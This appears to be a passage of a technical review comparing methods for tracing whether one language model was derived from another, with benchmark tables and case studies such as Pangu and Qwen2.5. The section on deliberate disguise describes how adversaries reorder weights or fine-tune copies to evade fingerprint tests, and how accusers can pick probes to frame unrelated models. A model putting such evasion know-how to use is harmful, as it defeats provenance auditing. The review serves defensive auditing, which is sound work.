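For example, with W = 2, σ = 1, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, the output contains 0.5 units of information and the gradient contains 2.25, which is 4.5 times as much. Of this 4.5, 4 comes from the spread, because doubling W doubles the spread of the output but quadruples that of the gradient. The remaining 0.5 comes from the gradient's mean, which also depends on W.

### Whether the theorem applies to an auditor

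The algebra is correct, given the approximation, but it assumes that the observer doesn't know X. All that the observer learns about W comes from how widely Y or D is spread. An auditor chooses the input and therefore knows it. If f is invertible, x isn't zero and there is no noise, a single output is enough to calculate W:

W = (f⁻¹(Y) − K) / x

In this case the gradient can't add anything.

The gradient still has no advantage when the outputs are noisy. We can treat the two-weight network as a single unit with W = 1.5 and K = 0, and again assume that each output has a typical error of 0.05. Dividing one output by the input of 2 estimates W with a typical error of 0.025. Estimating W from the gradient between inputs of 2 and 2.1 takes two queries and gives a typical error of about 0.7, 28 times as large. The theorem excludes straight lines like this one, but a slight curve would barely change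 these errors.

The theorem also assumes that the observer can measure the gradient exactly. As f approaches a straight line, c₂ approaches zero and the gradient's information grows without limit, because D becomes exactly c₁W. Any measurement error would keep that information finite.

A single unit is a poor guide to what can be learned from the gradients of a language model with billions of weights. In the two-weight network, the output and the input gradient depend on the weights only through the product w₁ · w₂, so neither can determine w₁ and w₂ separately. More information about the weights also doesn't necessarily make a better origin test. Fisher information measures how strongly an observation responds to a change in a weight, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A highly sensitive fingerprint might therefore separate a fine-tuned copy from its source as readily as it separates independent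 models.

The most direct objection is that ZeroPrint never observes a gradient. It computes J from the model's answers and the auditor's own prompts, so by the data-processing inequality, J can't contain more information about the weights than those answers do. Shao and colleagues use the same inequality in their proof to bound the information in Y. The theorem compares one output with one exact gradient, but an auditor has to choose between a set of answers and J, which is a summary of them.

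### Whether the gradient is a better summary

ZeroPrint's defenders can reply that a summary may be more useful because it discards information. In the Solar dispute, for example, subtracting each vector's mean made the comparison much more reliable. AttnDiff also worked better with differences between prompts than with the prompts themselves.

Suppose a system prompt raises the single unit's K from 0 to 4. The outputs for 2 and 2.1 change from 3 and 3.15 to 7 and 7.15, but their difference is still 0.15 and the estimated gradient is still 1.5. An auditor who doesn't know K can therefore calculate W from the difference, though not from one output. Similarly, a system prompt that adds a greeting to every answer might shift all the answer embeddings by about the same amount, and subtraction would remove most of the shift. But real changes in format are less regular. A chat template lowered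 ZeroPrint's AUC from 0.807 to 0.617, which wouldn't have happened if the template only added a constant.

ZeroPrint's lead over SEF, 0.720 against 0.581, appears to support this reply, since SEF embeds answers without subtracting anything. But SEF also used a different embedding model and 200 questions from four datasets, presumably with one answer to each, and ZeroPrint scored only 0.607 with one answer per prompt. Shao and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, with the same prompts, embedding model and number of repetitions for both methods.

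Even if subtraction helps, the regression may not. Let ΔX and ΔY be matrices whose columns are the input and output changes for one base prompt. The solution of the ridge regression is

J = ΔY (ΔXᵀΔX + αI)⁻¹ ΔXᵀ

Everything after ΔY depends only on the prompts and the embedding model, which are the same for the source and the suspect. J is therefore just a fixed recombination of the output changes. If the input changes are at right angles to one another and α is negligible, the dot product of the two models' matrices is

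Σ (Δyⱼ of the source · Δyⱼ of the suspect) / ‖Δxⱼ‖²

Comparing Jacobians is then much the same as comparing corresponding output changes, with extra weight on the variants whose prompt embeddings changed least. Those variants aren't obviously the best evidence of shared origin.

SetPrint leaves out the regression. Han and colleagues scale each output change to the same length, subtract the model's average change, and average the dot products of matching changes. With 200 queries for each method, SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.721 for ZeroPrint, and identified 40% of derived pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 32%. SetPrint also used more base prompts and altered them by swapping neighbouring letters instead of replacing words, which may account for some of the improvement. But the result shows that an auditor can do at least as well without estimating a Jacobian.

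Han and colleagues also tested whether it matters which alteration produced which output change. They shuffled the suspect's output changes among the variants of the same base prompt, so that the source's output change for one alteration was paired with the suspect's for another. The AUC fell only from 0.776 to 0.746. When they shuffled the output changes across all base prompts, it fell to 0.494, no better than chance. Most of the evidence therefore came from what the output changes for a base prompt had in common, whereas a Jacobian is meant to record how the output responds to each alteration.

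Those changes all depend on the answer to the base prompt, which the auditor subtracts from every variant's answer. Much of SetPrint's signal could therefore come from how the two models answer the base prompts, which an auditor can compare without estimating any gradient. Repeating the shuffle with ZeroPrint's word substitutions would show whether ZeroPrint's signal has the same source.

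## Forward and backward methods on the same altered models

REEF and TensorGuard were tested on different models, so their results can't show which approach works better. Shao and colleagues made a direct comparison possible with LeaFBench, a benchmark that runs static, forward and backward methods on the same altered models. They later used it for ZeroPrint.

### How LeaFBench works

LeaFBench covers seven model families: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama-1.1B. For each family, Shao and colleagues collected fine-tuned, quantized, merged and distilled versions from Hugging Face. With the originals, these make 65 sets of weights. They also ran each of the seven instruction-tuned models in 12 other ways, for example with a role-playing system prompt, a different temperature or retrieved documents. That adds 84 instances with unchanged weights,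 for a total of 149 in 13 categories.

Thirteen of the models serve as sources. They are the base and instruction-tuned versions from every family except TinyLlama, which supplies only its chat model. Comparing each source with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs. If every member of a source's family counts as derived, 279 of the pairs (about 14%) are derived.

| Method | Class | AUC | Derived pairs identified at a 1% false-positive rate | Runtime for four models |
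|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations of attention weights | Static | 0.995 | 99.2% | 44 seconds |
| HuRef | Static | 0.994 | 94.3% | 50 seconds |
| REEF | Forward | 0.896 | 63.4% | 44 seconds |
| Gradient test, adapted from TensorGuard | Backward | 0.798 | 37.4% | 110 seconds |
| TRAP | Forward, answers only | 0.712 | 22.7% | 10,999 seconds |
| Model Equality Testing | Forward, answers only | 0.654 | 35.6% | 75 seconds |
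| LLMmap | Forward, answers only | 0.632 | 25.3% | 78 seconds |
| SEF | Forward, answers only | 0.581 | 28.2% | 1,113 seconds |

REEF was more accurate than the gradient test, and it took less than half as long because it needs no backward pass. TRAP took about three hours, mostly because of the search for its suffixes, but an auditor has to run that search only once for each source.

The gradient test's 37.4% is only slightly better than the 35% of derived pairs an auditor could identify, with no false matches, by checking whether the two weight files were the same. The two models have identical weights in 97 of the 279 derived pairs. These are 84 instances that differ from an instruction-tuned source only in how they run, plus 13 comparisons of a source with itself.

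Methods that use only a model's answers have since caught up with the gradient test. SetPrint's 40% is slightly higher than the gradient test's result. Han and colleagues also tested LLM DNA, another answer-based method, with a trained classifier. Its AUC of 0.806 was slightly above the gradient test's, but it identified only 29% of derived pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

### How often a match is right

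An accused developer cares less about a test's true-positive rate than about the share of its matches that are correct, which also depends on how many of the suspects are derived:

share of matches that are correct = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of suspects that are derived, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. Suppose an auditor tests 100 suspects, five of which are derived, at a 1% false-positive rate. REEF would identify 5 × 0.634 = 3.17 derived models on average and falsely match 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 independent ones, so 77% of its matches would be correct. The gradient test would identify 1.87 derived models on average and make the same number of false matches, so 66% of its matches would be correct.

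| Derived models among 100 suspects | Standard deviations | REEF | Gradient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39% | 27% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| 50 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

These figures depend more on what share of the suspects are derived than on the choice of method. Even the best static method would be wrong half the time if only one suspect in 100 were derived. The methods differ more in how many derived models they miss. Out of five, REEF would miss about two and the gradient test about three.

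A stricter threshold would make matches more reliable. If five in every 100 models tested were derived, REEF's false-positive rate would have to be below 0.2% for 95% of its matches to be correct. LeaFBench is too small to set such a threshold, because 0.2% of its 1,658 pairs of unrelated models is about three pairs. The pairs also come from only seven model families, so they are far from statistically independent.

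### Differences between source models

REEF had a higher average AUC than the gradient test, and it had the higher AUC for eight of the 13 sources, with the gradient test ahead for the other five.

| Family | REEF, base source | REEF, instruction-tuned source | Gradient test, base source | Gradient test, instruction-tuned source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.933 | 0.411 |
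| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.934 | 0.946 | 0.717 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.912 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.847 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | – | 0.770 | – | 0.940 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.696 |

REEF's worst result is for Llama-2-7B, the model on which its developers based most of their evidence. The pattern of errors there is odd. Shao and colleagues also report a partial AUC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 5%. On the usual scale, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, a partial AUC of s means that over this range the test identified an average share of

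0.025 + 0.975 × (2s − 1)

of the derived models. REEF's partial AUC for Llama-2-7B was 0.872, which gives 75%. Its full AUC, the average over all false-positive rates, was also 75%. Loosening the threshold therefore identified almost no further models. About 15 of the 20 instances in the Llama 2 family must have scored above nearly every independent model, and the other five below nearly every one.

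Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to make a copy less similar to its source than unrelated models are. It seems more likely that the benchmark processed those five instances incorrectly, in which case REEF's true accuracy is higher than 0.896. Tang and colleagues found REEF scores of at least 0.995 for all six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B that they tested.

The gradient test scored 0.411 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is worse than guessing, although it scored 0.933 for the base model with the same dimensions. Its partial AUC for the Instruct model was 0.645, which means that it identified about 31% of derived models at strict thresholds. Yet 13 of the family's 25 instances, or 52%, have weights identical to the Instruct model's, and a stable fingerprint would have ranked all 13 at the top. The test's random noise, or differences in how each instance ran, apparently changed the fingerprint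 more than a change of family did.

The static methods, HuRef and the standard-deviation method, both had an AUC of 1.000 for 12 of the 13 sources. For TinyLlama, HuRef's AUC was 0.937 and the standard-deviation method's was 0.877.

Tests that use answers did better with instruction-tuned sources. TRAP's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.89 for these, compared with 0.50 to 0.71 for base models. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. The benchmark's make-up probably contributes too, because more than half of each family consists of the instruction-tuned model under different settings, and these variants are easier to match to that model than to the base model.

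### What the comparison leaves out

LeaFBench tests only one forward method that uses hidden states, REEF, and one backward method, the gradient test, so its results may reflect those two methods more than their classes. It predates TrFP and AttnDiff. The gradient test also differs from the published TensorGuard, because Shao and colleagues removed the parameter count from the fingerprint and compared fingerprints by correlation instead of distance. Their version took about 27 seconds per model, whereas TensorGuard's developers reported at least an hour. Since much of TensorGuard's fingerprint may reflect a model's dimensions, neither version shows how well gradients of the next-token loss could identify a model's origin.

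The group that built the benchmark also developed SEF and ZeroPrint. SEF is a simple baseline, and it came last. The group chose ZeroPrint's settings using the benchmark's models.

LeaFBench contains no pruned models and no models larger than 14 billion parameters. It also lacks pairs of independently trained models with identical architectures, such as Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA.

### Fine-tuning

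The type of alteration matters as much as the source. Shao and colleagues report the AUC for each type:

| Suspects | HuRef | Standard deviations | REEF | Gradient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned by the original developer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.888 |
| Otherwise fine-tuned | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| Fine-tuned with adapters | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.772 |
| Quantized | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.749 |
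| Merged | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.818 |
| Distilled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.886 |

The static methods do best for every type, but most of these models have had little further training. Tang and colleagues chose harder cases. Their results below are similarity scores, not AUCs, so each column needs to be compared with its average for unrelated pairs, shown in the last row. Those pairs come from seven other families, so the averages are only a rough guide for Llama 2.

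| Altered model | Cosine similarity of weights | HuRef | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (370 million tokens of further training) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 (13 billion) | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llemma (700 billion) | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B (pruned and retrained) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
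| OLMo-2-7B, quantized | – | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quantized | – | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| EvoLLM-JP-7B, average over three merged parents | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Average of unrelated pairs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Forward methods easily identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama-2-7B after 700 billion tokens of further training, about a third as many as Llama-2-7B was originally trained on. HuRef missed the link, but the direct cosine similarity between the two models' weights was still 0.51, far above the average of 0.03 for unrelated pairs.

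HuRef's invariance to permutation may explain why it did worse than the cruder comparison. HuRef gets this invariance by multiplying several matrices together, which compounds the changes to each. If further training leaves every matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its original, and the changes are random and unrelated to one another, the product of two such matrices has a similarity of about 0.5² = 0.25 to the original product. For a product of four, the similarity is about 0.06.

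Published scores for static methods also depend heavily on the code. For HuRef on Llemma, Tang and colleagues found 0.016, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found 0.226, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues found 0.510. Results for direct weight comparison disagree even more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported that it failed on WizardMath after only 1.8 billion tokens, with a score of 0.025, whereas the other two groups scored it above 0.99.

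The low score probably came from how the weights were aligned for comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues joined all the weights into one long list before comparing them, whereas Tang and colleagues first matched corresponding matrices. Adding even one token to the vocabulary gives the embedding table an extra row, so every later number in the list is compared with the wrong one. Shifting a list of random-looking numbers by a few thousand places reduces its cosine similarity with the original almost to zero, even if training has barely changed the weights.

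When a test includes many heavily altered models, forward methods can outperform static ones. In the larger of AttnDiff's tests on Llama-2-7B, direct weight comparison had an AUC of 0.957 and HuRef had 0.979, both slightly below REEF and AttnDiff. LeaFBench's ranking therefore partly reflects how few of its models are heavily retrained or differ in shape from their source.

### Quantization

On LeaFBench, quantization didn't affect the static methods. Direct weight comparison is less convenient because quantized files store packed codes instead of ordinary numbers. Tang and colleagues left out the comparison for that reason, though an auditor could convert the codes back first.

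HuRef's score of 0.01 for the quantized OLMo-2-7B is surprising, because HuRef scored above 0.97 on the two other quantized models that Tang and colleagues tested, so quantization alone probably isn't the cause. Tang and colleagues don't explain the result, but the code may have mishandled something particular to that model or its file.

REEF's scores for quantized models, 0.73 to 0.85, are close to its average for unrelated pairs, so they would be hard to use. TrFP did better, with scores from 0.83 to 0.92 for the quantized models and an average of 0.25 for unrelated pairs. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues had found REEF scores above 0.95 for a group that included a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B.

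### Merging

A merged model combines the weights of several parents, often as a weighted average. EvoLLM-JP-7B combines three models this way, and every method in Tang and colleagues' test scored it well above 0.5 with each parent. TrFP gave the lowest scores, 0.80 to 0.81, perhaps because averaging changes how much each layer alters the hidden state.

These scores don't prove that a method can identify the parents. All three parents were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, so any other model descended from it might have scored nearly as high. A better test would include such models as decoys.

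Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested FuseLLM-7B, whose developers started from Llama-2-7B and trained it to combine the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. REEF's scores were 0.9996 for Llama-2-7B, 0.671 for OpenLLaMA and 0.620 for MPT-7B. The team counted all three as successes because each score was above 0.5.

Since CKA is a cosine, each score corresponds to an angle, and angles obey the triangle inequality. FuseLLM is about 1.6° from Llama-2-7B and about 47.8° from OpenLLaMA, the latter corresponding to a score of 0.671. If the probes and layers were the same, Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA must be between 46.2° and 49.4° apart, which means a CKA between 0.65 and 0.69. REEF would therefore have matched these two independently trained models as well. Ordinary similarity between independent models explains the 0.671 better than anything FuseLLM learned from OpenLLaMA.

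Their results for another model of this kind, FuseChat-7B, look like a copying error. The three REEF scores are 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991, identical to the scores in the same table for three pruned versions of Llama-2-7B. Zhang, Liu and colleagues concluded from the FuseChat scores that only REEF still works when the merged models differ in size, so their conclusion needs a new test.

### Pruning

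Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the shape of any matrix. Static methods still work well after it. If weights follow a normal distribution and a developer removes the half closest to zero, the remaining weights account for 93% of the sum of squares. The cosine similarity between the pruned and original weights is then √0.93, or about 0.96. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured similarities between 0.956 and 0.962 for three models pruned this way.

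Forward methods have their clearest advantage on models altered by structured pruning, which removes whole units, attention heads or layers. Direct weight comparison scored almost zero on all six Sheared-LLaMA models, and HuRef scored between 0.29 and 0.57. AttnDiff scored at least 0.99 and TrFP at least 0.88.

REEF's advantage is less certain, because Tang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the high scores its developers reported for these models and got only 0.42 to 0.67 for five of the six. The sixth, a 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on chat data, scored 0.999, although the pruned model it came from scored 0.67. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would bring a pruned copy back towards the original. TrFP's scores show the same jump, from 0.91 to nearly 1, so the model file is probably worth checking.

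Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested more extreme pruning, without retraining the models afterwards. They reported that REEF still worked when they removed 90% of the parameters in selected blocks or 27 of the 32 layers. Removing 27 layers leaves only five, so that comparison must have used a layer other than layer 18. The pruned models' predictions were very poor at these extremes, so few people would have reason to prune a stolen model this heavily.

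### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher's answers. On LeaFBench's seven distilled models, the gradient test had an AUC of 0.886, REEF had 0.843, and both static methods had 1.000. However, all seven started with weights from the source family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers but began as Qwen2.5-14B, which LeaFBench counts as its source. The results therefore measure how well the methods recognize another kind of fine-tuning, not whether they can trace a student to its teacher.

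AttnDiff's results have the same limitation. It scored 0.987 for a distilled version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9998 for a distilled version of Llama-2-7B, but each version started from its source model's weights.

### Deliberate disguise

Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning can hide a model's origin by accident, but an adversary can also alter a copy to evade a test. The most studied alteration of this kind is reordering the model's internal units. In Tang and colleagues' permutation test, the strongest reordering reduced the cosine similarity of the weights to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, but HuRef stayed at 1.0000 and the forward methods' scores barely changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had reported a HuRef score of only 0.19 for a reordered Llama-2-7B. A consistent reordering cannot mathematically cause such a drop in HuRef, so the difference probably comes from the code.

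LeaFBench didn't test any changes designed to disguise weights. The standard-deviation method had the highest AUC on the benchmark, 0.995, but it is vulnerable to rescaling, so that result applies only to copies that nobody has tried to hide.

Training a copy to evade a forward method has had mixed results. Tang and colleagues simulated an adversary who knew exactly how TrFP works but not which probes the auditor would use. On the adversary's own probes, the copy's similarity to the source fell close to −1, far below that of unrelated models. On the auditor's private probes, the similarity stayed above the threshold of 0.5, and stronger attempts mainly damaged the model. The experiment covered only two models and 1,000 training steps, so it doesn't show what longer training could achieve.

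The earlier attack on AttnDiff, which also failed on new probes, did little harm to the model. The model's predictions on ordinary text improved during the attack, though less than during normal fine-tuning, so an adversary would have room to strengthen the attack. Both experiments suggest that auditors should keep their probes secret and replace any that leak.

Tests that use a model's answers are easier to evade. Simple disguises, such as rewriting prompts and adding noise to next-token scores, made little difference when Shao and colleagues tried them on ZeroPrint, or in the earlier LeaFBench experiments. On LeaFBench, TRAP's AUC with them was 0.767, about the same as with ordinary changes of settings. But Shao and colleagues also cite Nasery and colleagues, who found that attacks designed for specific tests could bypass existing tests while leaving the model almost as useful. None of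 these experiments included a disguise aimed at weight gradients.

Manipulation can also make an innocent developer look guilty. HuRef needs no prompts, but its score depends on a chosen set of tokens. *SELF* reports that a dishonest accuser can choose those tokens to raise the similarity between unrelated models. The same risk applies to any test where the accuser picks the probes, so a neutral party should choose them or draw them at random.

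### Choosing between the methods

An auditor with access to both models' weights should start with static methods, which take only about 11 seconds per model on LeaFBench's hardware and give unrelated models scores close to zero. Running at least two makes sense because direct weight comparison works after heavy retraining but not after reordering, while HuRef works after reordering but can fail after heavy retraining. A high score from either would be strong evidence of a shared origin, but low scores from both would not rule it out, since an adversary could both retrain and reorder a copy.

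Forward methods are most useful in that situation, and when the suspect has a different shape from the source. TrFP and AttnDiff have the best published results on pruned and heavily retrained models. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, TrFP gave unrelated models much lower scores than AttnDiff did. Both methods require running the suspect and recording its internal values, which is harder than reading a file if the model is very large.

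Forward methods also need less storage. HuRef's fingerprint takes up 384 MiB per model. For Llama-2-7B, that is over 100 times the size of REEF's fingerprint and about 5,000 times the size of TrFP's.

Tests based on weight gradients currently have no such advantage. They require the same access as static methods and more computation than REEF. The gradient test had a higher AUC than REEF for five sources, so it might improve a combined score, but Shao and colleagues didn't test combinations. When only answers are available, SetPrint is a better choice than ZeroPrint's estimated input gradients.

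## Cases where shared origin is hard to define

Even a perfect test of similarity could mislead, because two models can share a history without either being a copy of the other. The table below gives the result we would expect from each kind of test for five difficult pairs.

| Pair | What the models share | Static tests | Forward tests | Backward tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models fine-tuned from one base | The base's learned weights | Match | Match | Match |
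| Two models trained separately from the same starting weights | Random starting values | Match that fades with training | SeedPrints matches; others uncertain | TensorGuard matches |
| Two models trained on the same data from different seeds | Training data | No match | Similar hidden states, but no match with SeedPrints | TensorGuard matches |
| A merged model and one of its parents | Some of the parent's learned weights | Match | Match | Match |
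| A student trained from scratch and its teacher | The teacher's answers | No match | Answers may match | Estimated input gradients may match |

TensorGuard mostly measures a model's dimensions, so it matches the models within the second and third pairs if they have the same architecture. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived from another only if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters. By that definition, only the merged model is derived from the other model in its pair.

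### Siblings and the direction of descent

Researchers disagree about whether a test should match siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* treats them as related. It examined 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, 12 of them fine-tuned from Llama 2, and found extremely small p-values for all 69 pairs that it classed as non-independent. At most 12 of those pairs can include Llama 2 itself, so most of them must consist of two fine-tuned models.

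*Beyond QA Matching* accepts only the direct parent as a correct answer and includes siblings, other ancestors and descendants among the candidates as wrong answers. LeaFBench appears to count a model's whole family as derived from it, including the base model it came from. HuRef's perfect AUC for most instruction-tuned sources would be hard to explain if the base model counted as unrelated, since a base model should resemble its instruction-tuned version about as closely as that version's descendants do.

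A match between siblings shows only that they have a common ancestor. To find out whether one developer copied the other's fine-tuned model, an auditor can subtract the base model's weights from both models and compare what is left. Suppose the base has weights (3, 0.5), and two developers separately fine-tune it into A = (3.3, 0.5) and B = (3, 0.9). The cosine similarity between A and B is 0.99, but their changes from the base, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4), have a similarity of 0. If the second developer had started from A and made the same change, the result would have been C = (3.3, 0.9). Its change from the base, (0.3, 0.4), has a similarity of 0.6 with A's change. In practice, siblings trained on similar data may also change in similar ways, so the auditor would need other siblings for comparison.

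The same numbers show why similarity can't establish which model was derived from which. The distance from the base to A is 0.3, from A to C is 0.4, and from the base to C is 0.5. These distances suggest that A lies between the other two, but they would be the same if A had been derived from C and the base from A, or if the base and C had both been derived from A.

Targeted tests such as TRAP are asymmetric. Shao and colleagues point out that a fingerprint built from model A and checked on model B can give a different result from one built from B and checked on A. This difference doesn't show which model descends from the other, though. TRAP works better when the source is instruction-tuned, so the stronger result may only indicate which model answers more consistently.

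Some alterations leave evidence of which model came first because they destroy information. If model A's weights are model B's weights rounded to 16 possible values, A almost certainly came from B, since nobody could recover B's exact weights from A. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no such evidence, so the auditor has to rely on dated records.

### Merges with two parents

Averaging the siblings A and B gives a merged model with the weights (3.15, 0.7), which is at a distance of 0.25 from A, from B and from the base. The three distances are equal whenever the changes that produced A and B are at right angles to each other. Unrelated changes to billions of weights are nearly at right angles, so a merged model can be about as close to the base as to the models it was merged from.

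*Who Built This Model?* found almost this result in a real merge of two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B using different training methods. The paper's main score, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, was 1.000 against both parents and the base. A finer score, which compares the main directions of each weight matrix, was 0.978 and 0.972 for the parents and 0.965 for the base. This correctly places the parents above the base, but the margin is small, and the test didn't include other models fine-tuned from the same base.

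Subtracting the base helps here too. The merged model's change is (0.15, 0.2), which has a similarity of 0.6 with A's change and 0.8 with B's. In a large model, the similarity with an unrelated sibling's change would be close to zero. The merge recipe would give the parents and their proportions directly.

If a recipe shows that one parent contributed 5% of the average, it is unclear whether the merged model inherited the "substantial portion" of that parent's parameters that the definition requires. LeaFBench avoids the issue by assigning every merged model to a single family. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool for tracing open models, has separate verdicts for copies, quantized copies, fine-tuned models, more heavily retrained models, merges, models related only at the family level, and unrelated models. These categories are more useful than a single label because a developer accused of copying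 may have a good answer to one but not another.

### The same starting weights or the same data

Two models trained separately from the same random starting weights don't fit the definition, because they share no learned parameters. A static test might still match them. If what remains of the starting weights is as large as the changes made by training, and the two models' changes are unrelated, the models' cosine similarity is 0.5.

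How long a model's starting weights persist through training depends partly on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Suzuki and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1. If the decay acted directly on the weights, about half of each starting value would remain at the end. Training ten times longer with the same settings would leave about 0.2%.

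Suzuki and colleagues compared models by their text rather than their weights. They measured whether a classifier could identify which model had written a text when the models differed in only one or two respects. They gave each model the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages and let it continue. One classifier used only token frequencies, and the other was a neural network that read the text in order. Each result below is for three models, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

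| What differed between the models | Word-frequency classifier | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Starting weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Data order in fine-tuning, with the same base | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Base model, with the same fine-tuning data and order | 38.4% | 40.8% |

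Different starting weights alone made the models distinguishable, but data order affected word frequencies more. When only the order differed, the word-frequency classifier was about as accurate as when the starting weights differed too. The comparison used only three models per setting. The published error margins come from different splits of the texts, not from repeated training, so another three models might give a somewhat different result.

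The neural classifier could distinguish between three models fine-tuned from the same base about as well as between three models fine-tuned from separately trained bases. An auditor therefore can't conclude that two models have separate origins just because their texts are distinguishable.

Similar text is not good evidence of copying either. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training to 1 trillion tokens, the models became harder to tell apart, whether they differed in starting weights or data order. Public models trained on different data were much easier to distinguish. The neural classifier picked the correct model out of six 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. If an auditor's baseline contained only models trained on different data, a model trained separately on the source model's data could look like a copy.

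Earlier experiments showed that SeedPrints can distinguish models trained on the same data from different seeds. If models have the same starting weights but different training, an auditor could subtract those weights from each model and compare the changes. Unrelated changes would point to separate training. In either case, the best evidence would be each developer's seed, data records and earliest checkpoints.

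### Students and teachers

A student can learn a teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights, because it is trained only to match the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher is the two-weight network with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, which returns 1.5x. A student starts with both weights at 1 and is trained to return 3 for x = 2. The gradients for its two weights are equal at every training step, so the weights stay equal and end up at about 1.22 each. Their product is 1.5, so the student gives the same answer as the teacher for every input, but neither weight is close to the teacher's.

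The same principle applies to real students, which copy less perfectly. Thakur and Khoury's students, which also started from fresh weights, looked no more like their teacher in a static test than unrelated models did. A test of answers might match such a student to its teacher, but the student could also have learned similar answers from the same data or from the teacher's text that others had published online. The student's training data and logs of queries to the teacher would help distinguish these explanations.

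A benchmark's "derived" label can hide this difference. LeaFBench assigns one distilled model, "mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b", to the Mistral family. The name suggests that someone started with Mistral's weights and trained them on answers from a Qwen model, which was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The label is correct for the weights but leaves out both teachers. *Who Built This Model?* likewise compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose weights it started from.

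### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The Llama3-V dispute ended more clearly than most, when the model was withdrawn. Shao and colleagues describe the developers as a student group at Stanford and cite the case as a practical success for fingerprinting.

It also illustrates the sibling problem. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 was built on Meta's Llama 3. Anyone could legitimately have combined Llama 3 with an image encoder, and the result would have matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 in any test that mainly examined the language model. A high score on such a test would show only that both models came from Llama 3.

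Evidence of copying would have to come from what MiniCPM's developers added, including the weights that connect the image encoder to the language model and the changes their training made to Llama 3. Matching changes would be strong evidence that one model came from the other. Shared unusual abilities, learned from data that only MiniCPM's developers had, would also point to copying, although a model trained on MiniCPM's answers might pick up some of them. Dated checkpoints from both teams would show which model was copied.

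### Pangu and Qwen2.5

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", or copying a model's feed-forward layers to create several experts and then training further. Huawei's research division denied this on 5 July, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025).

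Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) provided the main evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which introduced the standard-deviation method described earlier. The correlations between the two models for the four kinds of attention matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they examined scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found similar patterns in the feed-forward layers.

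Later results make 0.927 look less exceptional, because independent models can score even higher. *Who Built This Model?* applied the same method to 27 pairs of models from different organizations. Fifteen scored above 0.7 and five scored above 0.927, including Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. A shared trend across layers may explain such scores, because any two sequences that rise steadily will correlate strongly, as (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) do at 0.98. The 27 pairs involve only eight models, so they don't give a precise false-match rate.

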